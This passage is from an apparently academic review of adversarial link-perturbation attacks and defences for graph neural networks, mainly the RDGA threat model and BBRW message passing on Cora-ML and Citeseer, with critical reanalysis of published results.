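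### Budgets given as a percentage of all links

On CLUSTER, Foth and colleagues gave the attacker one budget for the whole graph and measured accuracy over all the test nodes. Many other studies do the same, including Peng and Xu's 2026 test of MetaDist. In that test, MetaDist cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML from 85.6% to 73.8% by changing 5% of the links.

That 12-point loss came from changing 5% of Cora-ML's 8,416 links, which is about 420 changes, or one for every seven papers. If accuracy fell equally across all 2,995 papers, these changes caused about 350 extra errors, or nearly one per changed link. In the benchmark, Nettack with retraining fooled a GCN on about a third of Cora targets using one link per target, so it needed about three links per error. The comparison is rough because Cora and Cora-ML are different graphs, but it shows that an attack with a smaller percentage effect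 can cause more errors per changed link.

One reason is that the global attacker chooses the victims. MetaDist could leave the most secure papers alone, while Nettack had to attack every target on its list, including those with the most links and the largest margins. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that global attacks broke nodes of all degrees about equally, so the easy victims aren't necessarily the papers with few links. A link can also harm several papers at once, and all of those errors count in a global attack, whereas only the target's prediction counts in a targeted one.

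The two percentages also have different starting points, because accuracy after a global attack includes the papers that the model already misclassified on the clean graph (14.4% in this case), while the benchmark's misclassification rate excludes them.

Researchers also cannot convert one kind of result into the other by adding up the budgets. One link is 0.02% of the 5,069 links in the benchmark's version of Cora, so changing one link for each of the 2,708 papers would alter the equivalent of 53% of the links. The benchmark never applies these changes together, and if it did, a link added for one paper would alter the neighborhoods of others.

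The same percentage global budget can allow far more changes per node in one graph than in another. A 5% budget allows about 250 link changes in Cora, or one for every eleven papers. In Squirrel, which has 217,073 links among 5,201 pages, it allows almost 11,000, or about two for every page.

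## Accuracy loss when only links into the target can be attacked

The benchmark attacks change both directions of a link together. Hou and colleagues measured the accuracy loss under their restricted directed graph attack (RDGA), which protects the target's out-links but lets the attacker change any other link. The restriction makes no measurable difference for an ordinary GCN.

### Results for an undefended GCN

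Hou and colleagues used PGD to run evasion attacks on 20 random targets in each of ten splits, with budgets from 5% to 100% of the target's degree. They computed the transfer attacks on a two-layer GCN.

The table gives the percentage of targets that the GCN classified correctly under transfer attack. Accuracy under adaptive attack is the same or half a percentage point lower. The last row gives the MLP's accuracy.

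| Budget | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.5 | 59.0 |
| 5% | 88.0 | 54.5 |
| 10% | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| 15% | 83.0 | 45.5 |
| 20% | 76.5 | 41.0 |
| 25% | 66.0 | 36.5 |
| 50% | 40.5 | 10.5 |
| 100% | 12.0 | 4.5 |
| MLP, any budget | 73.5 | 49.0 |

The GCN becomes less accurate than the MLP at a link budget between 20% and 25% on Cora-ML, and between 10% and 15% on Citeseer. The average Cora-ML paper has 5.6 links, so a 25% budget is typically a single link. At that budget, the attack made about 26% of previously correct predictions wrong. The damage was similar in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, where one undirected link from a published attack made a GCN misclassify 26% to 32% of Cora targets, although the graphs and targets differ.

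With 20 targets per split, one prediction changes a split's accuracy by five points. The GCN's results varied between splits by 4 to 10 points, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly 1 to 3 points in each average. Accuracy also depends on which targets are chosen. The first version of the paper, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Can Directed Graph Neural Networks be Adversarially Robust?*, also reports accuracy on all test nodes, where the GCN scored 81.8% on Cora-ML and 66.2% on Citeseer. The Cora-ML targets were therefore easier than average and the Citeseer targets harder.

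The results for budgets below 25% are less trustworthy than the others because many are suspiciously regular. On Citeseer, the GCN loses exactly 4.5 points at each budget step from 0% to 25%. On Cora-ML, DiGCN, one of the networks built for directed graphs, loses exactly 7 points at each step, and its reported spread also shrinks almost evenly, from 7.4 to 6.7. The defence GRAND's accuracy on Cora-ML is exactly 9 points lower under the adaptive attack than under the transfer attack at all five budgets from 5% to 25%.

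Separate tests on 200 predictions would rarely produce such patterns. Accuracy should also change in jumps, because links are added whole and any budget from 5% to 20% is less than one link for a target with four links. Many of the low-budget figures look like interpolations between the results at 0% and 25%. The GCN's results on Cora-ML are less regular, with little change up to 10% and a steep fall after 15%.

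### Why protecting out-links does not help a model that symmetrises

In the 2023 version, Hou and colleagues ran the same test with an undirected attack, which changes both directions of a link together. The GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML was 66.0%, 40.5% and 12.0% at budgets of 25%, 50% and 100%, the same as under RDGA. MagNet with q = 0, its undirected setting, also scored the same under both attacks.

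If the model symmetrises the graph, an attacker who cannot make the target t cite a paper x can make x cite t instead, which uses the same amount of the budget and has the same effect. Hou and colleagues found that, with a 50% budget, the attack on the GCN used 96.32% of the budget on the target's in-links.

A second experiment raised the masking rate, the share of the target's possible out-links protected from attack, from 50% to 100%, while the budget stayed at 50% of the target's degree. The model, SoftMedian, symmetrises the graph and classified 73.0% of Cora-ML targets correctly at every masking rate. The current text extends the experiment down to a rate of 0% and reports that protection still makes no difference to undirected models.

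Deleting links is a partial exception. If t cites y but y does not cite t, an attacker can separate them only by deleting t's out-link to y, which a full mask forbids. Protection could therefore help even a symmetrising model if deletions were the attacker's best option. The constant 73.0% suggests they were not, which fits the evidence that attackers gain far more from adding links.

A social network that makes its users' accounts harder to hijack would thus gain nothing against link spam if its classifier symmetrises.

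### Networks built for directed graphs

DGCN, DiGCN and MagNet keep some information about direction, so they could in principle give less weight to links into the target. Hou and colleagues tested these models only against attack links computed on a GCN. The table shows the percentage of targets classified correctly.

| Model and graph | No attack | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGCN, Cora-ML | 89.5 | 76.5 | 54.5 | 38.0 |
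| DiGCN, Cora-ML | 85.0 | 50.0 | 40.5 | 29.0 |
| MagNet, Cora-ML | 88.5 | 70.5 | 59.5 | 54.0 |
| DGCN, Citeseer | 64.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |
| DiGCN, Citeseer | 66.0 | 41.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| MagNet, Citeseer | 68.0 | 51.5 | 35.0 | 35.0 |

At a 50% budget, all three are less accurate than the MLP on both graphs. At the full budget they do better than the GCN, but the attacker had chosen the links to fool a GCN.

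The MagNet rows make the model look better than either of its variants was. The 2023 version lists the two variants separately, and the current figures match the better one at each budget. On Cora-ML, the undirected variant fell from 88.5% to 35.5% at the full budget, while the directed variant fell from 69.5% to 54.0%, so neither had both the high starting accuracy and the high final accuracy. On Citeseer, the directed variant scored 42.5% with no attack, below the MLP's 49.0%.

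Using direction helped DGCN much more against small attacks than large ones. At a 25% budget on Cora-ML, its accuracy was 49.0% under the undirected attack and 76.5% under RDGA. At a 100% budget, it was 33.5% and 38.0%. For DiGCN, the gap between the two attacks grew from one point at 25% to 12.5 points at 100%. MagNet, a directed model, was about equally accurate under both attacks.

Forged in-links still affect the target because all three networks use in-links as well as out-links. *A Magnetic Framelet-Based Convolutional Neural Network for Directed Graphs* (2022) describes the matrix that MagNet uses, in which a one-way link has magnitude ½ in either direction. A forged citation of t therefore counts as much as a genuine reference made by t. The model could learn to discount in-links, but training on the clean graph does little to encourage this because in-links there are good evidence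 of a paper's class.

A forged link can do more in DGCN, because one of its matrices connects papers that the same paper cites. If x already cites eight other papers, a forged citation from x to t connects t to those eight as well as to x, so t can gain nine new neighbours from one link. The eight papers probably belong to x's subject.

Hou and colleagues give no adaptive results for the three networks because they found no simple way to compute the gradients that PGD needs, but an adaptive test doesn't require gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues used a greedy search that tries every possible change to a link of the target or its neighbours, runs the model each time and keeps the most damaging change. It was the most effective of their attacks on single nodes. Under RDGA, the search would skip the target's out-links. For a Cora-ML paper with five links and a full budget, it would take roughly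 75,000 runs of the model, which is slow but feasible on a small graph. Until someone runs such a test, the table gives only upper limits on the accuracy of these networks under attack.

### Existing defences under RDGA

Hou and colleagues also tested other researchers' defences for undirected graphs. Most appear in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. Two that do not are HANG, which is based on differential equations, and NoisyGNN, which adds random noise inside the network. All figures are for Cora-ML except those in the last column.

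| Model | No attack | 25%, adaptive | 50%, adaptive | 100%, transfer | 100%, adaptive | Citeseer, 100%, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 89.5 | 66.0 | 40.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 4.5 |
| APPNP | 90.5 | 80.5 | 66.0 | 44.0 | 43.5 | 8.5 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 90.5 | 65.5 | 34.0 | 21.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| RobustGCN | 88.0 | 66.0 | 36.0 | 17.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| GRAND | 85.5 | 65.0 | 51.0 | 45.0 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
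| GNNGuard | 90.0 | 75.0 | 61.0 | 75.0 | 28.0 | 8.5 |
| GARNET | 90.5 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 27.0 |
| HANG | 91.0 | 77.5 | 71.0 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 28.0 |
| NoisyGNN | 90.0 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 26.0 |
| SoftMedian | 91.5 | 83.0 | 73.0 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 26.0 |
| RUNG | 92.0 | 85.0 | 76.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that in most cases these models do worse than the MLP under adaptive attack, which is right for the larger budgets but not for the 25% budget on Cora-ML, where seven of the eleven models still beat the MLP's accuracy of 73.5%. At 50% only RUNG does, by less than the uncertainty in the figures, and at 100% none does. On Citeseer, every model is below the MLP at 50%.

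GNNGuard has the largest gap between transfer and adaptive results. At the full budget on Cora-ML, its accuracy was 75.0% when the links came from an attack on a GCN, slightly higher than the MLP's, but only 28.0% when the attack was computed on GNNGuard itself. GNNGuard filters out dissimilar neighbours, which removes most links computed on a GCN, but an adaptive attacker can choose papers similar enough to the target to pass the filter.

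For GARNET, HANG, NoisyGNN and RUNG, the adaptive attack lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points more than the transfer attack. These defences may depend less on the attacker not knowing how they work, or PGD may have been poor at finding links that would make them misclassify nodes.

Another study with some of the same authors makes the RUNG result look odd. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, introduced RUNG to fix a weakness of median-like defences such as SoftMedian. In those models each forged link pulls the target's representation by a limited amount, but the pulls add up as the budget grows. RUNG instead gives a link the weight

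max(0, 1/y − 1/γ),

where y is the difference between the representations of the two nodes after an adjustment for their degrees, and γ is a cut-off. With γ = 2, a link has weight 1.5 at a difference of 0.5, weight 0.5 at a difference of 1, and no weight at a difference of 2 or more.

In that study's adaptive test on Cora-ML, which used undirected links, RUNG kept 72.7% accuracy at a 50% budget and 70.7% at 100%. Under RDGA, its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 50.0%. Restricting the attacker cannot make the best possible attack stronger, so the extra loss must come from other differences between the tests. One possible cause is RUNG's cut-off, γ, which the RUNG study tuned for robustness. The RDGA study lists the learning rate, weight decay and dropout as the general settings it tuned, so its version of RUNG may have had a less suitable γ.

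The GCN shows the opposite pattern, with lower accuracy in the RUNG study (12.0% at a 50% budget) than under RDGA (40.5%), although both studies attacked Cora-ML with PGD. Link direction cannot explain this gap either, since the GCN did equally well under directed and undirected attacks in the 2023 comparison. Budget rounding and the mix of targets could contribute. If the attacker rounds down, a 50% budget allows no changes for a target with one link, which would protect every such target. Comparing models within one study is safer than comparing their accuracy across studies.

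### Models that use only out-links

If forged in-links cause the accuracy loss, an obvious remedy is to ignore them. Hou and colleagues built GCN-RW, a GCN that averages only over the papers each paper cites. The 2023 version of their paper also includes the same change to APPNP, called APPNP-RW here, and variants of both models that use only in-links. All results are for Cora-ML.

| Model | No attack | 100%, transfer | 25%, adaptive | 50%, adaptive | 100%, adaptive |
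|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-RW (out-links only) | 86.5 | 86.5 | 52.0 | 28.0 | 10.5 |
| APPNP-RW (out-links only) | 85.5 | 85.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 11.5 |
| GCN, in-links only | 78.0 | 3.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| APPNP, in-links only | 78.5 | 9.5 | 18.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The models that use only in-links fail completely. The transfer attack doesn't lower GCN-RW's accuracy at any of the three main budgets, because nearly all the links in that attack point at the target and GCN-RW ignores them. Under an adaptive attack, however, GCN-RW is less accurate than the ordinary GCN at all three budgets, with 52.0% against 66.0% at the 25% budget. Running only the transfer test would therefore have led a defender to replace the ordinary GCN with an even less robust model.

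With no attack, the out-link models are about 8 points more accurate than the in-link models. This may be because citations tend to concentrate on a few well-known papers, which leaves many others with no in-links to learn from. Hou and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that out-links are more reliable, but that seems less likely, because Rossi and colleagues found that on Cora-ML, in-link neighbours share a paper's class slightly more often than out-link neighbours do.

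### The two-step route to the target

The adaptive attacker defeats GCN-RW by changing the papers that the target cites. Suppose target t cites only paper z, and z cites nothing. The text of t doesn't indicate its class, so t scores 0. Paper z supports the right class with a score of +1, and an unrelated paper x scores −3. A simple two-layer model replaces each paper's score with the average of its own score and its neighbours' scores, then repeats this with the new scores.

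If the model uses only out-links, the first layer gives t a score of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and leaves z at 1, because z has no neighbours. The second layer gives t a score of (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and the prediction is correct.

Now the attacker makes x cite t. Neither t nor z has a new out-link, so the score of t stays at 0.75, and adding more such citations would not change it. If the attacker instead makes z cite x, the first layer gives z a score of (1 − 3)/2 = −1. The second layer then averages 0.5 and −1, which gives t a score of −0.25 and flips the prediction, even though the target's own reference list hasn't changed.

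The same two changes have different effects on a model that symmetrises.

| Added link | Score of t, out-links only | Score of t, symmetrised |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| x cites t | +0.75 | −0.56 |
| z cites x | −0.25 | −0.08 |

The direct citation and the indirect change both flip the symmetrised model's prediction, but the direct citation does much more damage, so an attacker would choose it. Only the indirect change works against the out-link model.

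In the attacks that Hou and colleagues ran with a 50% link budget, the attacker used 96.32% of the budget on the target's in-links against the GCN, and 65.55% on the out-links of the target's neighbours against GCN-RW.

The remaining third of that budget was probably wasted, because no other link that RDGA allows can affect a two-layer model that uses only out-links. Some of it may have gone to targets that cite nothing in the collection, because no permitted change can affect their predictions. These targets may also explain part of the 10.5% accuracy that GCN-RW keeps at the full budget. If the rest was wasted because the search was imperfect, a better attack would lower accuracy further at the smaller budgets.

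The damage from each indirect link depends on the lengths of the reference lists of t and z. The weight of x in the final score of t is 1/(m_t m_z), where m_t and m_z are the numbers of papers averaged for t and z, including t and z themselves. In the example the weight is 1/(2 × 2), or one quarter. If z had already cited ten papers, m_z would be 12 after the attack and the weight only 1/24. Long reference lists would give some protection, but the average Cora-ML paper cites only 2.8 others in the collection.

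Hou and colleagues also put GCN-RW at a disadvantage by setting the budget as a percentage of all the target's links, including the in-links that the model ignores. For a paper that cites two works and receives eight citations, a 100% budget allows ten changes, and the attacker can make all of them in the reference lists of the two works it cites. In an ordinary GCN, the same paper would have ten real neighbours to offset the forged ones. If the budget were a percentage of out-links alone, GCN-RW would look less fragile, though attackers could still use the two-step route.

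APPNP-RW loses even more accuracy at small budgets, falling to 30.0% at a budget of 25%. Its longer reach is a plausible cause. Hou and colleagues ran APPNP for ten steps with a jump probability of 0.1. If self-links are ignored, the target's own prediction then has a weight of 0.1, and its direct neighbours' predictions have a combined weight of 0.09. The remaining 0.81 comes from walks of two or more steps, each of which follows at least one link that the attacker may change.

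These results depend on how much RDGA lets the attacker do away from the target. If the attacker could only create fake followers, GCN-RW would keep its 86.5% accuracy.

### RDGA compared with a purely indirect attack

Because an attacker can do so much damage without touching the target's links, Hou and colleagues also measured how much more damage forging in-links adds. They compared RDGA with an adaptive attack limited to indirect changes, using the Citeseer dataset and BBRW-GCN, a model that can weight in-links and out-links differently.

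| Attack | No attack | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect changes only | 61.5 | 60.0 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| RDGA | 61.5 | 43.0 | 27.0 | 20.5 |

At a 25% budget, the indirect attack lowered the model's accuracy by 1.5 points, while RDGA lowered it by 18.5. The difference was between 14 and 19 points at all three budgets, which is large even though results varied by up to 14 points between splits. Zügner and colleagues also found indirect attacks much weaker than direct ones, but their direct attacker could change links in both directions.

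The gap depends on how much weight a model gives to in-links, and Hou and colleagues measured it for only one model on one graph. It should be zero for GCN-RW, because forged in-links have no effect on that model and the best RDGA is already an indirect attack. It is probably larger for an ordinary GCN than in the table, because the attacker used almost the whole budget on direct in-links. Giving in-links less weight therefore weakens the direct attack, but it also gives more weight to the out-links that the indirect attack uses.

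## Defence by trusting out-links more than in-links

A model that uses only out-links ignores forged citations of the target, but it gives too much influence to the papers that the target cites. Hou and colleagues therefore keep both kinds of link and give out-links more weight, a method they call biased bidirectional random walk (BBRW) message passing. It prevents most of the damage from link attacks on Cora-ML but helps much less on Citeseer.

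### How BBRW weights each direction

BBRW replaces the adjacency matrix with

A_β = βA + (1 − β)Aᵀ

and then divides each row by its sum. In the average for a node, each out-link neighbour has weight β and each in-link neighbour has weight 1 − β. If two nodes link to each other, the weights add up to 1. Setting β = 1 gives the out-link model, β = 0 gives the in-link model, and β = 0.5 treats both directions alike, as symmetrisation does. The rest of the network stays the same, so BBRW fits into many existing models, including other defences, and takes no more computing power than they do.

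Consider again a target with three out-links and two in-links, whose five neighbours all score +1. The attacker adds b in-links from nodes that score −1. Leaving out the target's own score, the average becomes

[3β + (2 − b)(1 − β)] / [3β + (2 + b)(1 − β)].

It reaches zero when

b = 2 + 3β/(1 − β).

Each genuine in-link cancels one forged in-link, and each out-link cancels β/(1 − β) of them, or four when β = 0.8. The last two columns of the table show how many forged links the attacker needs to push the average below zero.

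| β | Links for a tie at −1 | Links to flip, neighbours at −1 | Links to flip, neighbours at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | No number is enough | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A 100% budget allows five links here. At β = 0.8, five links are far too few if the new neighbours score −1 and just enough if they score −3.

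The protection depends on the target having out-links. If a paper cites nothing, all its links have the same weight, 1 − β, which cancels when BBRW divides by the row sum. The attacker then needs the same number of forged links at every β below 1, apart from the effect of the paper's own text. Mutual links also weaken the protection. At β = 0.8, a fake follower's link has weight 0.2, but this rises to 1 if the target follows back.

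### Balancing the direct and indirect routes

Values of β closer to 1 look better in the table but strengthen the indirect attack, in which the attacker changes the reference list of a paper that the target cites. Hou and colleagues therefore look for the β that minimises the stronger of the two attacks. They measure an attack's strength by the weight that one new link gives the attacker's paper in the target's representation after two rounds of averaging.

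Let D_v be the weighted number of links of node v, which is 1 for the node itself, plus β for each out-link and 1 − β for each in-link. In the indirect attack, target t cites z, and the attacker makes z cite x₁. The influence of x₁ reaches t over two out-links, so its weight is

β² / (D_t D_z).

In the direct attack, the attacker makes x₂ cite t. The new link takes only one step, and the other round of averaging keeps the score where it is, either at t or at x₂. Adding these two possibilities gives

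(1 − β)(1/D_t + 1/D_x₂) / D_t.

Raising β strengthens the indirect attack and, if the D values stay fixed, weakens the direct one. The best β makes the two equal. Cancelling D_t and writing

k = D_z (1/D_t + 1/D_x₂) / 2

turns this condition into β² = 2k(1 − β), which has the solution

β* = √(k² + 2k) − k.

For k = 1, β* is √3 − 1, or about 0.73, and both sides of the condition equal about 0.54. The second-to-last line of the printed proof drops a factor of 2, which would make β* about 0.62, but the final formula is correct.

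A larger k requires a higher β. k is larger when z has many links, because they dilute the link the attacker adds to it, or when t and x₂ have few. Hou and colleagues sampled 10,000 sets of three papers from Cora-ML and found a median β* of 0.79, with 80% of the values between 0.68 and 0.92. The corresponding median k is about 1.5, with 80% of the values between 0.7 and 5.3.

The formula does not give β directly because k contains the D values, which depend on β. Suppose t has three out-links and three in-links, x₂ has two of each, and z has two out-links and twelve in-links, all counted after the attack. Then D_t is 4 and D_x₂ is 3 at every β, but D_z is 13 − 10β. Computing k at β = 0.5 gives β* = 0.85. Recomputing k at β = 0.85 gives 0.77, and further rounds settle at 0.79, the value that balances the two attacks.

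The calculation also simplifies the attacker's choices. It compares one direct link with one indirect link between randomly sampled papers, whereas an attacker would look for an x₂ or a z with few links. It measures a new neighbour's influence but does not account for the neighbour's score. It also assumes that the attacker can change z's out-links. If this requires a break-in that the attacker cannot carry out, the indirect term disappears and the best β is 1.

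### Varying β in experiments

When Hou and colleagues varied β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, accuracy under adaptive attack was highest at a β of about 0.8 on Cora-ML and between 0.7 and 0.8 on Citeseer. These values agree well with the sampled median. Under transfer attacks, accuracy kept rising with β because nearly all the transferred links point at the target. A defender who tuned β on transfer attacks would therefore choose a value too high for adaptive attacks.

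Without an attack, accuracy changes little over a wide range of β. In the 2023 version of the study, Hou and colleagues found that accuracy on Cora-ML was stable from β = 0.2 to 0.8. They also found that adding BBRW to three models changed clean accuracy over all test nodes by between −1.3 and +0.8 points across both graphs.

Under a full adaptive budget on Cora-ML, the out-link GCN (β = 1) keeps 10.5% accuracy, while the GCN with BBRW (β = 0.8) keeps 75.0%. This large improvement needs some explanation, because lowering β to 0.8 reduces β², the numerator of the indirect attack's weight, by only 36%.

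The denominators may account for much of the difference. Suppose z cites nothing and 20 papers cite it. If the attacker makes z cite x₁, an out-link model gives x₁ half the weight in z's new average and z itself the other half. At β = 0.8, BBRW also counts the 20 genuine citations, with a combined weight of 4, so the weight of x₁ falls to 0.8/5.8, or 14%. In-links therefore help BBRW protect the papers that the target cites, which often have many genuine citations.

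### Results on Cora-ML

Hou and colleagues added BBRW to GCN, APPNP and SoftMedian, and attacked the models with PGD under RDGA. The table gives the percentage of targets classified correctly.

| Model | No attack | 25%, adaptive | 50%, adaptive | 100%, transfer | 100%, adaptive | 100%, adaptive, without BBRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBRW-GCN | 90.0 | 89.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 12.0 |
| BBRW-APPNP | 91.0 | 87.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 69.0 | 43.5 |
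| BBRW-SoftMedian | 92.0 | 92.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 47.5 |

BBRW improves the GCN by 63 points at the full budget, far more than chance could explain. It works best combined with SoftMedian, reaching 84.5%, which is 34.5 points above RUNG, the best defence without BBRW. The two methods complement each other because BBRW reduces the weight of forged in-links, while the soft median limits the effect of an extreme score from any link.

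The MLP, which doesn't use the graph, classified 73.5% of the same targets correctly. At budgets of 25% and 50%, all three BBRW models beat it by at least 9.5 points. At the full budget, only BBRW-SoftMedian clearly beats it. BBRW-GCN is ahead by just 1.5 points, less than the uncertainty in its average, and BBRW-APPNP does worse than the MLP.

An adaptive attacker still relies mainly on direct links. Against BBRW-SoftMedian with β = 0.7, the attacker used 14.0% of the link budget on the out-links of the target's neighbours, 14.4% on links elsewhere, and the remaining 72% or so on the target's in-links. Against the out-link GCN, the attacker used most of the budget on the neighbours' out-links. The mixture used against BBRW-SoftMedian fits the aim of BBRW, which is to leave neither route much stronger than the other.

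### Results on Citeseer

The same test on Citeseer was much less successful.

| Model | No attack | 25%, adaptive | 50%, adaptive | 100%, transfer | 100%, adaptive | 100%, adaptive, without BBRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBRW-GCN | 61.5 | 43.0 | 27.0 | 26.0 | 20.5 | 4.5 |
| BBRW-APPNP | 69.0 | 59.0 | 26.5 | 43.5 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| BBRW-SoftMedian | 59.5 | 58.5 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 | 26.0 |

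The MLP's accuracy on Citeseer is 49.0%. BBRW-GCN falls below that, to 44.5%, at a budget of only 20%, although the figures for budgets under 25% are less reliable than the rest. No BBRW model beats the MLP at budgets of 50% and 100%. Hou and colleagues write that most BBRW variants outperform the MLP under adaptive attack, which is true on Cora-ML but not on Citeseer at these budgets.

On Citeseer, BBRW also improves every model, but not enough to make the GCN a good defence. At the 50% and 100% budgets, BBRW-GCN is less accurate than six defences that ignore direction, including GRAND, RUNG and plain SoftMedian. On a graph like this, a defender would gain more from pooling neighbours robustly than from weighting the two directions differently, and would gain most from doing both.

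Transfer attacks also overstate the robustness of BBRW-APPNP. At a 50% budget, its accuracy is 55.0% under a transfer attack but 26.5% under an adaptive one. APPNP spreads scores over ten steps instead of two, which gives an adaptive attacker many more indirect routes than the formula for β* accounts for.

Hou and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two graphs, but sparsity probably contributes. The average Citeseer paper has half as many out-links as the average Cora-ML paper, so more Citeseer papers are likely to have no out-links for BBRW to favour. The papers that a target cites also have fewer genuine links to dilute a forged one. Indirect changes alone considerably damaged BBRW-GCN on Citeseer, so forged in-links don't account for all of the damage.

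### How far the adaptive tests can be trusted

At masking rates below 100%, the attacker can change some of the target's out-links. The results at these rates give reason to doubt the strength of the attacks. The 2023 version reports these results for Cora-ML at a 50% budget, with the best β for each rate.

| Masking rate | SoftMedian | BBRW-SoftMedian | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.0 | 86.5 | 0.7 |
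| 70% | 73.0 | 87.5 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 73.0 | 87.5 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 73.0 | 89.0 | 0.8 |

BBRW-SoftMedian lost only 2.5 points when half of the possible out-links became available. This small loss is surprising because BBRW gives a forged out-link more weight than a model that treats both directions alike does. In the five-neighbour example, the neighbours provide 3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.7 units of support at β = 0.7. Each new out-link to a node that scores −1 removes 0.7, so four such links flip the prediction. With β = 0.5, the attacker would need six.

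A masking rate of 50% leaves about 1,500 possible out-links for each Cora-ML target, more than enough to find four bad neighbours. A strong attacker should therefore do at least as much damage to a model with β = 0.7 as to one that symmetrises, yet the β = 0.7 model's measured accuracy was 13.5 points higher. PGD may have failed to find the most damaging out-links, or the experiment may have restricted them further. If PGD failed, it may also have missed damaging links in the main tests, in which case BBRW's true worst-case accuracy would be lower than the tables show.

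PGD was the strongest of three attacks in most of Hou and colleagues' comparisons on BBRW models. It did less well when Ngo and colleagues ranked seven attacks by their damage to a GCN on three citation graphs, with an average rank of 4.9, behind Nettack at 2.2 and FGA at 3.4. Those attacks changed both directions of a link together, so the ranking may not apply to RDGA.

An easy check would be to attack BBRW-GCN with the links that defeated the out-link GCN. These links target the route that BBRW leaves partly open, whereas the published transfer attacks come from an ordinary GCN, which hardly uses that route. Combining these links with direct in-links would be an even better test.

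The choice of β may also make the results slightly too favourable. Hou and colleagues tuned it over eleven values, and the best value changed with the masking rate. A real defender has to fix β before knowing the attacker's budget. If they chose β by accuracy on the attacked targets, the chosen value may have done well partly by chance. That could account for a few points, but not for a 63-point gain.

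### Other attacks and datasets

Hou and colleagues also tested a global attack. BBRW-GCN did better than the GCN at every budget, with the largest gains at the larger budgets. This version of RDGA protects the out-links of all the test nodes, which make up 80% of the graph. Most papers that a test paper cites therefore have protected out-links too. The attacker loses many of the ways to attack indirectly, which makes the global test easier than the targeted one for a model that relies on out-links.

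BBRW also kept more accuracy than the undefended models on three further citation or reference graphs (ogbn-arxiv, PubMed and WikiCS) at budgets of up to 50%. Hou and colleagues then compared BBRW with a GCN, at budgets of up to 100%, on four graphs from other fields: AmazonPhoto and AmazonComputers, which link products that customers buy together, and graphs from Flickr and Reddit. They report that the GCN lost accuracy quickly even at small budgets, while BBRW stayed fairly stable on all four.

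These four graphs are weaker evidence for trusting out-links than they seem. When two products sell together, neither is obviously the source of the link, and neither created it. Researchers often store such graphs with every link running both ways. Each genuine link then has a weight of β + (1 − β) = 1 whatever β is, while a forged in-link has a weight of only 1 − β. The forged links would stand out because the attack adds them in one direction, which is not evidence that out-links deserve more trust. A filter that deletes all one-way links would work even better. On a real shopping site, an attacker would create purchases of both products together, and the site would record a normal two-way link.

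In 2023, Hou and colleagues named global and poisoning attacks as future work, but the current text adds only the global attack, so poisoning remains untested. Under poisoning, the forged links would also affect the weights the model learns, which might change the best β.

### When out-links are the less trustworthy kind

BBRW depends on the assumption that the attacker can forge links to the target more easily than links from it. Hou and colleagues support this with examples such as fake followers. They cite as precedents PageRank and TrustRank, which rank web pages, and EigenTrust, which rates computers in file-sharing networks.

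The precedents support the assumption less well than the examples do. All three algorithms judge a node mainly by the links or ratings it receives, and give more weight to those from well-regarded nodes. This makes sense because the owner of a spam page can link to many respectable sites but cannot easily make them link back, so a link from a trusted site is useful evidence. BBRW cannot distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones, because it gives a citation from a leading researcher the same low weight as one from a fake paper.

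The assumption fails when the target belongs to the attacker. Suppose a fraudulent account has three out-links and two in-links, and all five neighbours support the correct label, "fraud". To avoid detection, the owner adds out-links to honest accounts that score −1. The average now reaches zero when

b = 3 + 2(1 − β)/β.

The table compares this account with a victim that has the same five links and receives forged in-links.

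| β | Forged in-links needed against the victim | New out-links needed by the fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 4 |

Setting β to 0.8 protects the victim well, but the fraudster then needs fewer links than under symmetrisation. Hou and colleagues recommend a β below 0.5 if in-links are more reliable. The formula for β* applies with the directions swapped, as long as the attacker can also forge links into the accounts that link to the target. The best β is 1 − (√(k² + 2k) − k), or about 0.27 for k = 1, with k computed for the reversed links. Hou and colleagues give no results for this attack.

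Many platforms have both kinds of target, and no single β suits both. A separate β for each node would fit the theory better, because k varies between nodes. But the defender would need to know which accounts are honest, and that is often the label the classifier is meant to predict.

Learning the balance from data doesn't solve this problem. *Directed Homophily-Aware Graph Neural Network* (2025) uses learned gates to adjust how much information passes through, and these can pick up differences between directions in how often neighbours share a class. Such differences matter for accuracy on a clean graph, but a clean graph contains no forged links, so training on it doesn't reveal which direction is easier to forge. The defender has to choose β based on who can create which links.

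### The lack of independent tests

No group other than Hou and colleagues appears to have published results for BBRW by December 2026, three and a half years after the first version of their paper. The eight defences in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues do not include BBRW.

Outside tests matter because defences in this field have often failed them, including most of those that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked. BBRW starts from a better position because its inventors tested it with adaptive attacks from the beginning and reported the poor results on Citeseer. However, they used general-purpose attacks and did not design one specifically for BBRW.

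The existing benchmark could not test BBRW fairly without changes, because its attacks alter both directions of a link together. Each forged link would have the full weight of a mutual link, leaving BBRW no forged in-links to discount.

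## Links brought in by newly created nodes

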